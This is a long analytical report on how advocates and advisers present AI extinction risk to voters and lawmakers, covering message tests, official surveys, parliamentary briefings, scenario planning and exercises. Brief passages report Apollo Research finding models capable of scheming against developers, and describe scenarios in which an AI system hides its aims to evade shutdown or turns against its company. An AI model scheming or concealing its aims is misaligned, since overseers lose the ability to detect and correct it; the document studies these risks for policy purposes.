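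Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why people pay little attention to the risk of extinction from AI: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI. They also use Google searches to show what does attract attention. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after prominent warnings, whereas searches for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" rose together in August 2025, when the press reported the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. The researchers caution against reading too much into such peaks, which may only reflect the news.

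### What a message test cannot show

MaxDiff measures how compelling messages are relative to one another. In each question, respondents choose one "most compelling" and one "least compelling" message, so the scores of all 18 messages average about zero. Several messages would have negative scores even if every message made people more willing to act, or if none had any effect. The test had no control group, and it recorded what people said would move them, not whether they later signed anything or called anyone.

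When researchers ask about extinction on its own, the public looks much more receptive. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy organisation, issued a one-sentence statement saying the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement in a July 2023 poll, though only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Trippenbach and colleagues cite various polls in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. In their own five-country survey from June 2025, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. People seem to worry about both, but they choose jobs when they have to pick one.

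According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi found in one experiment that people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about AI's current harms. This weakens the common objection that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems, but it leaves open whether such talk diverts money or regulators' attention.

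Jobs came first in the ranking of themes, but in Menon and Zhang's experiment, which had a control group, forecasts about jobs raised concern about unemployment without raising support for retraining or any other policy. The message test's focus groups may help explain this. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and they often thought retraining was up to them. A campaign about jobs may therefore get attention more easily than votes for a bill.

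The test also covered only a few messages. One of the three on mental health, about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled the theme's average below zero. Without it, the average was zero. Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style, but three sentences cannot cover everything an advocate might say about extinction. A respondent who rejects a line about the end of humanity might respond differently to one about a stolen AI system that attacks hospitals.

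The paper argues from its results that campaigners should mobilise people over harms they already care about, then press for measures that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and liability rules. It acknowledges that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots. This is a serious weakness in the strategy, because age limits would do nothing about an AI system that can break into computer networks. The strategy works only if someone ensures that the law covers more than the harm that prompted it.

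There may already be enough public support for regulating AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a national survey in which 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But people rank AI low when comparing it with problems such as war and unemployment, so a lawmaker can know that most voters agree with her about AI and still expect few of them to base their vote on it.

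### What officials already think

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from US counties, cities and townships in spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 504 in spring 2023, after its release. The share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

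No advocate's message in the experiments had an effect close to that size. The survey can't establish the cause, because much else happened that year, but a product that officials could try for themselves had come out and received heavy news coverage. The officials also became more pessimistic about the long run. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be good and 35% expected it to be bad. In 2023, 22% expected it to be good and 55% expected it to be bad.

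As in Menon and Zhang's experiment, worrying about AI did not always lead officials to support a remedy. Almost half expected AI to reduce jobs in their community. Three quarters favoured retraining, but 58% opposed a universal basic income. Party affiliation affected the policies they supported much more than the effects they expected. An adviser could therefore convince a Republican and a Democrat that a risk is real without getting them to support the same bill.

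Across the two surveys, 52% of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. Hatz and colleagues surveyed no state or federal lawmakers, and their results are three years old. Newer evidence on state legislators is more limited, and neither of the two studies below tested messages. In an article accepted in September 2025, Schiff uses four case studies and a survey of 129 legislators in 44 states to examine how AI policy, which at first looked bipartisan, becomes partisan. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that most of the 40 state legislators who answered an anonymous poll used AI at work, but that there was still confusion about how to regulate it and who should do so.

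### Briefings in Washington

No experiment has compared messages on national lawmakers, so the best evidence comes from people who have briefed them. Akash Wasil, then working on policy at CAIS, had about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023, most of which he got by emailing technology staff he didn't know. He describes the meetings under the name Orpheus in the forum dialogue *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. Most staff were curious and grateful for someone who would answer basic questions, though he had expected them to dismiss extinction as science fiction. They were also behind on AI, which was one of many subjects they had to follow.

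The staff's interest rarely led to plans. Many seemed worried about extinction and said they were glad somebody was working on it, but did not expect their own member to take it up. About one office in ten said its member was very interested and thinking about legislation. Wasil counted about four people who cared a lot about the risk and could advance a bill. He thinks most of the trip's value probably came from finding such allies.

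Many staff asked whether he had draft legislation. He had spent weeks considering what a government body for AI should do, but his ideas for a licensing system were in a paper of more than 20 pages. The staff wanted something their office could introduce, amend or reject, and he concluded that he should have brought a bill and a one-page summary.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, brought its own draft bill to congressional offices. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, reported 406 congressional meetings in under two years and was struck by how many staff had never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe. The group published the model legislation in April 2024 and revised it a year later to appeal more to Republicans, giving private auditors a larger role and government officials a smaller one. The draft gave staff something specific to discuss, and three offices accepted the group's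 edits to their own bills.

None of those three bills passed. Green-Lowe blames an unusually unproductive Congress, and that is probably part of the reason. But staff also often asked him what other groups thought of his policy, which they could not learn from a good draft. Most offices want to back bills that can pass, so they need to know who else supports a bill. His account comes from a 2025 fundraising appeal, written when the group expected to close within 30 days without new money, so he had good reason to present its work favourably.

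### How ControlAI briefs parliamentarians

ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, has published the most detailed account of such briefings. Its adviser Leticia García Martínez held 140 introductory briefings with UK parliamentarians and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. All but 14 reached a parliamentarian in person. The House of Commons accounted for 42% of the briefings, the House of Lords for 35%, and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for 22%.

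In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes first showing parliamentarians the CAIS statement and its signatories, who include the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Parliamentarians read down the page and recognise names. She then asks what could have worried these people so much, and only then explains how companies develop AI. If she began by claiming that AI could cause extinction, the listener would ask how, and she would have to prove it on the spot as an unknown campaigner.

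Her explanations avoid technical terms. She says that AI is "grown, not built" because it learns from data in ways its developers can't fully trace, whereas engineers write ordinary software line by line. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that they are safe before the public uses them, and argues that AI's makers should have to do the same if it is similarly dangerous. The analogy is easy to repeat, but it obscures the fact that nobody yet knows which tests would show that an advanced AI system is safe, while engineers can already calculate what load a bridge will bear.

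As evidence of loss of control, she uses examples of what AI systems have done. In one experiment, Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, found that leading models were capable of scheming against their developers' intentions. She can show a video of the results that is under two minutes long, or a newspaper article about them. These examples help with listeners who have seen only weak AI products, such as the staffer who told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes.

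Finally, she asks the parliamentarian to publicly support a campaign statement. The response is a better measure of success than the conversation, because lawmakers and their staff are polite even to visitors who bore them. By May 2025, she had met about 70 lawmakers, and one in three had agreed. Before the campaign started, staff and MPs had predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction".

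*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes learning to explain the next step earlier in the conversation. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing halfway through to ask what they could do about the problem: "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." A local politician knows how to pursue a constituent's complaint about a bus service. Superintelligence has no obvious next step, so the adviser has to suggest one that a single backbencher can take, such as a parliamentary question, a speech or a signature.

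García Martínez disagrees with the strategy that the message test recommends. She thinks an advocate who changes the message to suit the audience will lose that audience's trust, because lawmakers talk to one another and will notice. She considers the early feedback against the word "extinction" too small a sample to justify giving up a central point. Her advice on honesty is sound, but it doesn't rule out starting with jobs or fraud if the advocate is also open about the larger worry. She reports that fake sexualised images made some parliamentarians doubt that existing law was adequate and want to learn more, so a more immediate harm did help start the discussion.

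### What does a signed statement prove?

A list of eminent names gives a busy lawmaker a quick reason to keep listening. It shows her that people who understand the field take the technical argument seriously, which helps because she can't check it herself. The CAIS statement works well for this because it is short and some of its signatories compete with one another.

The signed statement is weaker evidence about the risk than it looks. It gives no probability, date or measure. A scientist who puts the risk at 10% could sign it, and so could one who puts it at one in a thousand but thinks even that deserves attention. Because the list includes only people who agreed to sign, it can't show how many experts refused or how widely experts' estimates vary. They varied widely in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. Many of the signatories have also read the same arguments and persuaded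 one another, so their hundreds of signatures can't be counted as independent findings.

Some parliamentarians tell García Martínez that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors. She replies that scientists with no such interest have also signed the statement, that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to warn the public. Her reply answers the charge well by showing that the signatories are sincere, but it doesn't show that they are right. An adviser who uses the statement should present it as a reason to examine the question and be ready to say how much experts disagree.

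ControlAI's statement relies on the CAIS one. Its first sentence reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, but leaves out the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories then welcome specialised AI for science, medicine and growth, call superintelligent AI a threat to national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. They acknowledge that experts have warned of extinction, but they do not have to say themselves that AI could cause it.

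### How unusual are 125 signatures?

By May 5, 2026, the statement had 125 supporters. An assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, which lgonza co-wrote, compares the campaign with eight others in British politics and ranks it at or near the top for speed. The assessment is only partly independent, because its writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI could comment on the draft. The writers disclose this, invite criticism, and publish enough figures for others to check the comparison.

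Of the 125 supporters, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were MPs. The table includes only MPs and gives the assessment's totals as yearly rates.

| Campaign | What MPs put their names to | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, from 2024 | A statement on superintelligence and binding rules | About 35 | About 3 |
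| Zero Hour, from 2020 | A bill on climate and nature | About 35 | About 1–2 |
| People's Pledge, from 2011 | A referendum on the European Union | About 87 | About 3–5 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, from 2005 | A parliamentary motion for a climate law | About 118 | About 10–20 |

On this count ControlAI recruited MPs as fast as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. It looks faster if peers and members of the devolved legislatures are included, which is reasonable because its staff spent much of their time briefing them. It also had a harder subject, since the other campaigns concerned climate change and Europe, which politicians had argued about for years. The motion behind the Big Ask also committed its signatories to little. The assessment therefore supports the more modest conclusion that a small team without contacts gained support for an unfamiliar cause about as fast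 as some well-known campaigns did for familiar ones.

Winning signatures also doesn't always change the law. The Big Ask helped to produce the Climate Change Act of 2008. ControlAI's supporters have taken part in House of Lords debates on superintelligence, and in March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it when lgonza and a co-author published their assessment. Most of the people ControlAI briefs are backbenchers, who can't put a government bill before Parliament. Over roughly the same period, official records list at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

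The briefings also had no comparison group, and García Martínez reported her own results. Lawmakers who accepted an invitation were probably more interested in AI than those who ignored it, so some who signed might have taken up the issue without her. She acknowledges that AI-related harms and the visible pace of development also helped.

### Why did lawmakers sign?

Much of the apparent conflict with the message test comes from asking different questions. Americans had to choose the message most likely to make them act, while parliamentarians had to accept or refuse one request. A message can be the least popular of six and still win over a large minority. The 125 supporters were only about 9% of the UK's parliamentarians. Ordinary voters also seem receptive when asked a simple question about extinction, since 70% agreed with the CAIS wording. The results can therefore be explained without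 assuming that lawmakers find extinction more persuasive than the public does.

Lawmakers might still be more receptive in one respect, because dealing with national risks is part of their job. The surveys of local officials suggest that many also want information they don't have. But no one has briefed comparable lawmakers on jobs or children and then made the same request. Such a briefing might have won more signatures than García Martínez's.

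Personal contact probably helped. A 45-minute conversation, unlike a survey message, lets a lawmaker raise objections and the adviser answer the one that matters. When one parliamentarian said that a company's board would stop any AI system that posed unacceptable risks, García Martínez could ask whether boards always work perfectly. But the assessment's figures suggest that many people signed without such a conversation. It reports that 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. If each of the 160 or so meetings reached one new politician, about 78 signed after a meeting, and the other 47 signed by email or before a meeting began.

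The evidence for expert authority is mixed. García Martínez, who has watched this more often than almost anyone, saw parliamentarians take the subject more seriously after reading a page of famous names. But expert forecasts did not change policy preferences in Menon and Zhang's experiment. In the message test, statements about jobs and children did better when they described the risk than when they appealed to consensus. Famous names may impress people more than the word "experts" does, or they may mainly persuade people to hear the argument.

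The evidence better fits the explanation that signing was relatively easy. The statement commits its supporters to no particular law, and it asks the government to do something it had already promised. Signing also seems to have become easier as the campaign grew. García Martínez reports that the first ten supporters were the hardest to find, because nobody wanted to be alone on the list. After 40 or 50, colleagues began to introduce one another and each new signature took less work. This would also explain why the success rate rose from one in three to nearly one in two, although the two figures may count meetings differently. Still, the assessment rates the request as demanding because supporters had to back it publicly, and staff who knew Parliament had expected the word "extinction" to frighten everyone away.

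ControlAI could test some of these explanations. It could randomly choose which of the UK's roughly 1,400 parliamentarians to invite first, then compare what the two groups say and sign before inviting the second group. It could also open half of its briefings with the CAIS statement and half with a recent cyberattack, ending both with the same request. With 70 briefings of each kind, a difference of less than about 16 percentage points could easily be chance, so the test would detect only large effects, but it would still provide better evidence than any briefer has now.

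### Briefings with few growth curves

This method relies little on the trends that dominate expert debate. García Martínez mentions that AI's abilities are advancing faster than people's understanding of them, but her main talking points are expert statements, polls, press coverage, safety rules in other industries and examples of AI behaviour. She jokes that one robot doing a backflip conveys the coming change better than any polished pitch. Wasil discussed sudden improvements in AI only as part of a longer list of dangers, and later wished he had emphasised them more.

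Some briefing materials do mention growth. Torres's *Congressional Briefing Printouts* offers a four-page handout for meetings in Washington that covers who is sounding the alarm and then how fast AI's capabilities are growing. The accompanying *cheat sheet* of statistics to mention in conversation includes poll results, the number of people who signed the CAIS statement and one company head's estimate that the chance of a catastrophe is 10–25%, but no doubling time.

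The briefers hardly used growth curves, so their success doesn't show that the curves would have failed. Leaving them out lets a lawmaker support rules for powerful AI without accepting anybody's extrapolation, but it also leaves the timing open. Lawmakers who sign ControlAI's statement agree that the government should act, but the statement sets no deadline. If a minister answers that she will publish a bill when parliamentary time allows, the signatories have no agreed date to hold her to.

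## Can scenarios and exercises do what a forecast cannot?

A forecast assigns a probability or date to a defined event, so a minister has to decide whether to believe it. A scenario describes one possible future in detail, and planners can use it without thinking it the most likely one. A minister who refuses to set a deadline for AI legislation because experts disagree about timing can still use scenarios to ask whether her department's plans would work if AI advanced slowly, steadily or very fast.

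*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, gives one reason why officials have made little use of forecasts. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular decision would raise or lower that chance. A scenario can include the decision and follow its consequences, but she can't use it to work out how much to spend preparing for a future that may never happen.

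### How to build a set of scenarios

Planners usually write several scenarios together. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five. Its method comes from the office's first set of scenarios, developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The team began with five important and highly uncertain drivers, such as AI's capability and cooperation between countries. It defined two plausible extremes for each driver in 2030, which gave 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and eliminated implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the team wrote each one as a narrative.

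The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) started with 25 drivers and kept nine. It dropped those that were mainly causes or effects of others, such as job losses, which depend largely on how autonomously AI can work. Nine yes-or-no drivers give 512 combinations, and ruling out one pair of values removes a quarter of them, so a few judgements about what is plausible largely determine which combinations remain. CFG ruled out an escalating AI race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it thought AI was unlikely to become a national security priority without that automation. This is debatable, since the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, when AI could do very little research on its own.

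CFG also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it thought misuse mattered more for policy, not because it considered these futures unlikely. A reader who estimated the risk of misuse by counting scenarios would therefore get the wrong answer. After consulting 20 experts, CFG settled on five main futures: slow progress, domination by a few companies, an arms race, international agreement, and a "takeoff" in which AI systems automate their own improvement.

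The scenarios in such a set assume different growth trends. In CFG's scenarios, the computing power of the largest training runs initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the slowest future and 3.5-fold in the fastest, and growth later slows in all of them. An official who doubts that a trend will last can look at the future in which it fades instead of arguing with the adviser about the growth rate.

### Three futures and three policies

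Once the scenarios are written, officials test each policy against all of them. The table shows this test for three invented policies, using the three levels of AI capability in 2030 that the Government Office for Science describes.

| Policy | AI beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks | AI beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
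| Replace hospital software that its makers no longer fix | Useful, because AI already beats experts at cybersecurity | Useful, for the same reason | Useful, but far from enough |
| Retrain office workers to supervise AI systems | Useful, because AI still needs regular human help | Depends on whether employers keep people involved | Mostly wasted, because few people can still contribute to such work |
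| Prepare an emergency plan for runaway automated AI research | Little use, because AI can't fully automate the research | Little use, because automation brings diminishing returns | Potentially the most valuable of the three |

The hospital software is worth replacing in every future in the table, so the health committee can approve the replacement without deciding how fast AI will advance. The emergency plan pays off only in the third future. If the plan costs £20 million and would prevent £1 billion of damage in that future, it is worth the money only if that future has more than a 2% chance of happening. The table shows that this decision depends on a probability, but the committee has to get the probability from a forecast.

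A department that planned retraining only around how capable AI becomes would miss how differently AI with the same capability could affect jobs. The Government Office for Science wrote two scenarios for the middle column. In one, employers keep people involved in most tasks and create many new jobs. In the other, the same technology replaces large numbers of office workers.

Robust policies are also not always the best ones. A measure that helps slightly in every future could use up money that would have prevented a disaster in one of them. Officials who favour robust policies may therefore end up with sensible, general measures and no plan for the worst case.

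### What have the published sets told officials to do?

The Government Office for Science asks departments how they would meet their objectives in each of its scenarios, which signs would show that a scenario was approaching, and where their plans would fail. Officials can also choose the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. The office recommends no policies and gives no likelihoods for the scenarios. It leaves out any new action by the UK government so that departments can add their own.

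The Department of Health and Social Care tried this, but assumed that AI would become highly capable. It used three of the five scenarios and dropped the two in which progress slows, reasoning that the strategic question was how the health system would use and govern advanced AI, not whether advanced AI would exist. The remaining scenarios help the department find plans that would fail under pressure, but not plans that spend heavily on AI that never arrives. The department then interviewed clinicians, regulators and other experts to refine the scenarios. Its published account describes this process but doesn't name any plan that changed as a result.

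The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* is much more prescriptive. Its evaluators scored more than 40 ideas for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the five futures, then recommended 20 to the EU and its member states. They called for immediate work on six:

- a unified European capital market
- AI experts in government, at close to industry pay
- faster permits for data centres
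- AI-based cyber defence for critical infrastructure
- research on making AI models harder to misuse
- basic research on AI safety

Hiring experts is easy to defend, since understanding AI is useful to a government in any future. Reforming the capital market is harder to defend. CFG thinks the reform would be critical in an arms race or if a few companies dominated, but less urgent if progress slowed. It also rates the reform as very difficult and politically unlikely. CFG warns against picking single measures from its list, because many depend on one another. A measure that depends on several others may fail because of an ordinary budget dispute, even if it would work in every AI future.

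*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, offers four scenarios as a baseline for analysing AI's effects. According to the OECD, they range from stalled to accelerated development. The stalled case is useful because the British set has nothing quite like it. Even in the slowest British scenario, AI writes nearly all code by 2030.

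In the middle British trajectory, AI in 2030 can complete tasks that take an experienced person a month or longer. Extending METR's trend lines gave 2027 or early 2028 for month-long tasks, but only for software and only at 50% success. The British trajectory requires errors to be rare and covers most work that people can do remotely, so both can be right.

These sets resemble one another partly because their makers consulted some of the same people. Hobbs and Docherty commented on CFG's scenarios. Hobbs also advised the Government Office for Science, as did Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who had advised CFG. An official who finds rapid takeoff in several sets shouldn't count it as several independent opinions.

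Readers can also mistake the scenario builders' choices for findings. The Government Office for Science lists as a key finding that AI capabilities will continue to increase. But it had set its lowest capability score at systems substantially more capable than today's, so every scenario had to include an increase. *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis* reports that all of CFG's futures bring major change, but CFG had chosen them partly to provoke thought. Both conclusions may well be true, but the evidence for them has to come from research on AI.

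Scenarios also go out of date. The first British set did not reach the public until April 2025, and the office had rewritten every scenario by June 2026. A department that tests its plans only once will soon be relying on an outdated picture of AI.

### Acting while experts disagree

Sarma and colleagues wrote their April 2026 study for officials who can't wait for experts to agree about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They mainly use the term to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They expect the disagreement to last until AGI either arrives or clearly fails to. They compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is.

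The study advises decision makers to treat the general shift towards earlier forecasts as a real signal, accept that some uncertainty will remain, favour investments that are useful in many futures, and match the timing of each response to the problem it addresses. For example, a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, so governments need to test models before release. Labour policy can respond to measured job losses, but governments have to build benefit systems and retraining programmes beforehand because these take years to set up.

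Sarma and colleagues take the downsides of acting early seriously. If AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, a government that started preparing in the 2020s will still have useful experts and testing facilities. But badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend starting with measures that would be worth having anyway.

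Officials who accept the same scenarios may still disagree about which policies are robust across them, because that depends on what a government wants. Sarma and colleagues advise continuous support for American AI research and competitiveness, whatever one believes about timelines. But in the British Take-Off scenario, developers neglect safety because of competition with China, so more support for competitiveness could make that future worse.

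According to the study itself, many of its preparations would come too late if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some company leaders expect. The study synthesizes existing work and did not test whether officials who follow its principles make better decisions. Language models wrote most of the text under the direction of researchers who checked it.

### *AI 2027*, a single detailed story

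The government and think-tank sets sketch several futures, while *AI 2027* follows one almost month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it in April 2025. A fictional American company automates AI research, and China steals one of its models. The company then finds evidence that its newest AI system is working against it. In one ending, the company continues anyway, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and regains control.

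*AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its authors wrote the story one period at a time, asking at each stage what would happen next. When they reached the end, they discarded the draft and started again. They added the hopeful ending later, starting from roughly the same premises. They said they aimed to predict accurately, not to recommend policies, but they also wanted to start a broad debate and offered prizes for alternative scenarios. *Europe 2031*, a more recent story about the EU, has a more direct purpose and ends with five recommendations.

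Vice President JD Vance is the best-known reader of "AI 2027" in government. In May 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. The story's hopeful ending depends on the leading American company slowing down, and reading it had apparently not convinced Vance that this was realistic.

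*AI 2027* also reached officials indirectly. CFG used the story's projections of computing power as an upper limit for most of the scenarios it wrote for policymakers, and Kokotajlo and Lifland gave CFG feedback. This shows that the story had readers and some influence on other planning work, but not that any government changed a policy because of it.

### Does detail make a story too convincing?

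Each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true as written. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones did. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader who finds each step believable may easily think the whole story is likely.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this error in 1983 and called it the conjunction fallacy. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked one group of professional analysts to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though a break after an invasion is only one way relations could end. The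 invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break, which made it easier to believe.

Sarma and colleagues report a similar dispute about *AI 2027*. Sceptics object that plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole, while supporters reply that critics of a detailed story have to identify the step they reject. But a critic can doubt the whole story without rejecting any step. If a story has ten steps and she thinks each is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the whole story has only about an 11% chance.

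Supporters also reply that a scenario tests plans rather than predicting events. A hospital can learn from a drill for a kitchen fire even if the real fire starts in the laundry. This is a good defence of the British scenarios, which claim only to be plausible. It works less well for *AI 2027*, which was meant as a prediction, though its authors have since moved their median dates later.

A better defence of the scenario is that its outcome can be more likely than its exact story. People could lose control of AI in a different year, at a different company and without any theft by China. The 11% in the example applies to only one of many paths that could lead to the same outcome. Officials would therefore be wrong to dismiss the danger because the story is too specific, just as they would be wrong to think it likely because the story is vivid.

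An adviser can guard against both mistakes by asking officials to estimate the chance of the outcome before and after they read the story. If their estimate rises sharply, the adviser should ask what they learned. They may have found a route to the outcome that they hadn't considered, which is a good reason to change their minds. If they can only say that the outcome now feels more real, the detail has probably misled them.

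### Can the policy survive its own story?

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have proposed "scenario scrutiny", in which anyone advocating an AI policy tries to write a plausible, concrete scenario where it makes the world better. They think many proposals fail this test because the writer has to say who acts, what they know at the time and how others respond. Unlike the British stress test, which runs a policy through finished futures, scenario scrutiny starts with the policy, and its supporters have to write a future in which it works.

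The British MPs' amendment would let a minister order emergency shutdowns of AI systems, but that power could be hard to use in the Take-Off scenario. The most advanced AI system in the scenario hides its aims, so its failures look like isolated incidents and every repair seems to work. The minister might never see the emergency that would justify the order. By then AI also runs critical systems, so a shutdown could interrupt essential services. The leading systems are American, so a British order might not reach them.

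The amendment could still work well against an attack that uses computers in Britain. But the exercise shows that its supporters would also need a standard of evidence for acting early, backup systems for essential services, and an agreement with the United States. They could add all three to the proposal before an emergency occurs.

But a skilled writer can make almost any policy succeed on paper by inventing a cooperative Chinese government or an AI system that fails in an obvious way. Scenario scrutiny is therefore better at finding gaps in a policy than at proving that it works. The test is harder if an opponent of the policy writes the other side's moves.

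### Playing out a crisis

In a tabletop exercise, each player represents a different side. One person might play the president, and others the head of an AI company, the Chinese government or the AI systems. A facilitator describes a situation, the players decide what to do, and the facilitator announces the results and starts the next round. A minister who assumes that a company will hand over its safety data may find that the person playing its chief executive refuses.

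Governments have begun to work through AI futures with outside experts. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, co-hosted the work behind *AI National Security Scenarios* with Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios* explores what different paths of AI development could mean for national and global security, and urges governments to act immediately. It records scenarios and recommendations, so it can't show whether taking part improved anyone's decisions.

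The most extensive evidence on exercises comes from Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and companies developing advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games over four years. Facilitators repeatedly saw races between players become unstable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last, and cybersecurity proved crucial. The researchers believe the game effectively showed players how complex AI governance is, but they rely on facilitators' observations.

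Facilitators' observations are weak evidence about the real world, because facilitators also decide what the AI systems can do and what happens after each move. If they believe that races end badly, races in the game probably will too, and players may adopt the facilitators' opinions while believing they reached them on their own. Running the same exercise with a facilitator who expects slow progress would help show which results depend on the facilitator's beliefs.

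No published study seems to compare officials who played out an AI crisis with similar officials who only read a briefing. Organisers of an exercise could still record whether each official knew who had the legal power to act, how long the group took to reach a decision, and which information it lacked. Six months later, they could check whether anyone had fixed the problems the exercise revealed.

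## What does a missed forecast cost the adviser?

An adviser who gives a minister a date can't control whether events meet it, unlike the facilitator of an exercise, who decides when the crisis comes. If he warns that AI could transform the economy by 2027 and it doesn't, the minister may stop listening to him, and perhaps to anyone else who warns about AI. But if he gives no date, she has a reason to deal with something else first.

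Predicting a near date probably helps the adviser less than he hopes. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, forecasts of earlier job losses generally did not increase support for any policy, and 125 supporters backed ControlAI's statement although it included no year. How much a missed forecast hurts the adviser depends on how often AI forecasts are wrong, in which direction, and how officials react.

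### Two early warnings

In a September 2023 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy called claims of imminent superintelligence speculative. He wrote that these claims extrapolated a recent trend, in which more data and computing power produced better systems, and that many trends in machine learning had been short-lived. He thought that high-quality text might run out, that costs would be hard to sustain if investors lost enthusiasm, and that progress at the same pace would need new technical breakthroughs.

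He worried less about advisers' reputations than about what officials might do if they believed the claims. They might require licences that small companies couldn't obtain, tighten export controls too far, or neglect privacy and civil rights. A Lawfare article made a similar point about Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts. If superintelligence were only three years away, governments could justify almost anything to build it first, including nationalising AI companies. A wrong date can therefore do more harm to other people than to the adviser.

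Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear*, expected AI to keep improving, but unevenly. Progress might plateau if investors cut funding before AI became profitable, or if researchers had to switch to a different technical approach. During a plateau, officials would relax, industry would press for weaker rules, and people would remember which advisers had predicted rapid danger. Leicht called this a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect and thought it would discredit those advisers' later proposals.

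Meanwhile, chips would keep getting cheaper and more businesses would build AI into their work. When progress resumed, developers could use all that computing power at once and new systems would spread quickly, so their flaws would do more harm. Officials would be least willing to prepare just before progress resumed, when preparation was most needed.

O'Shaughnessy was partly right about breakthroughs, since some of the later progress came from training models to reason in steps. But the money did not run out, and the leading companies' revenue grew much faster in 2025 than forecasters expected. The plateau Leicht feared did not show up in METR's measurements, though many people believed in August 2025 that it had arrived.

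### A plateau in the headlines

OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. A backlash against the model's colder manner led the company to bring back an older one, according to Roytburg's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (2025). Altman had written in January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. By August he was calling the term unhelpful, as Goldman reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (2025).

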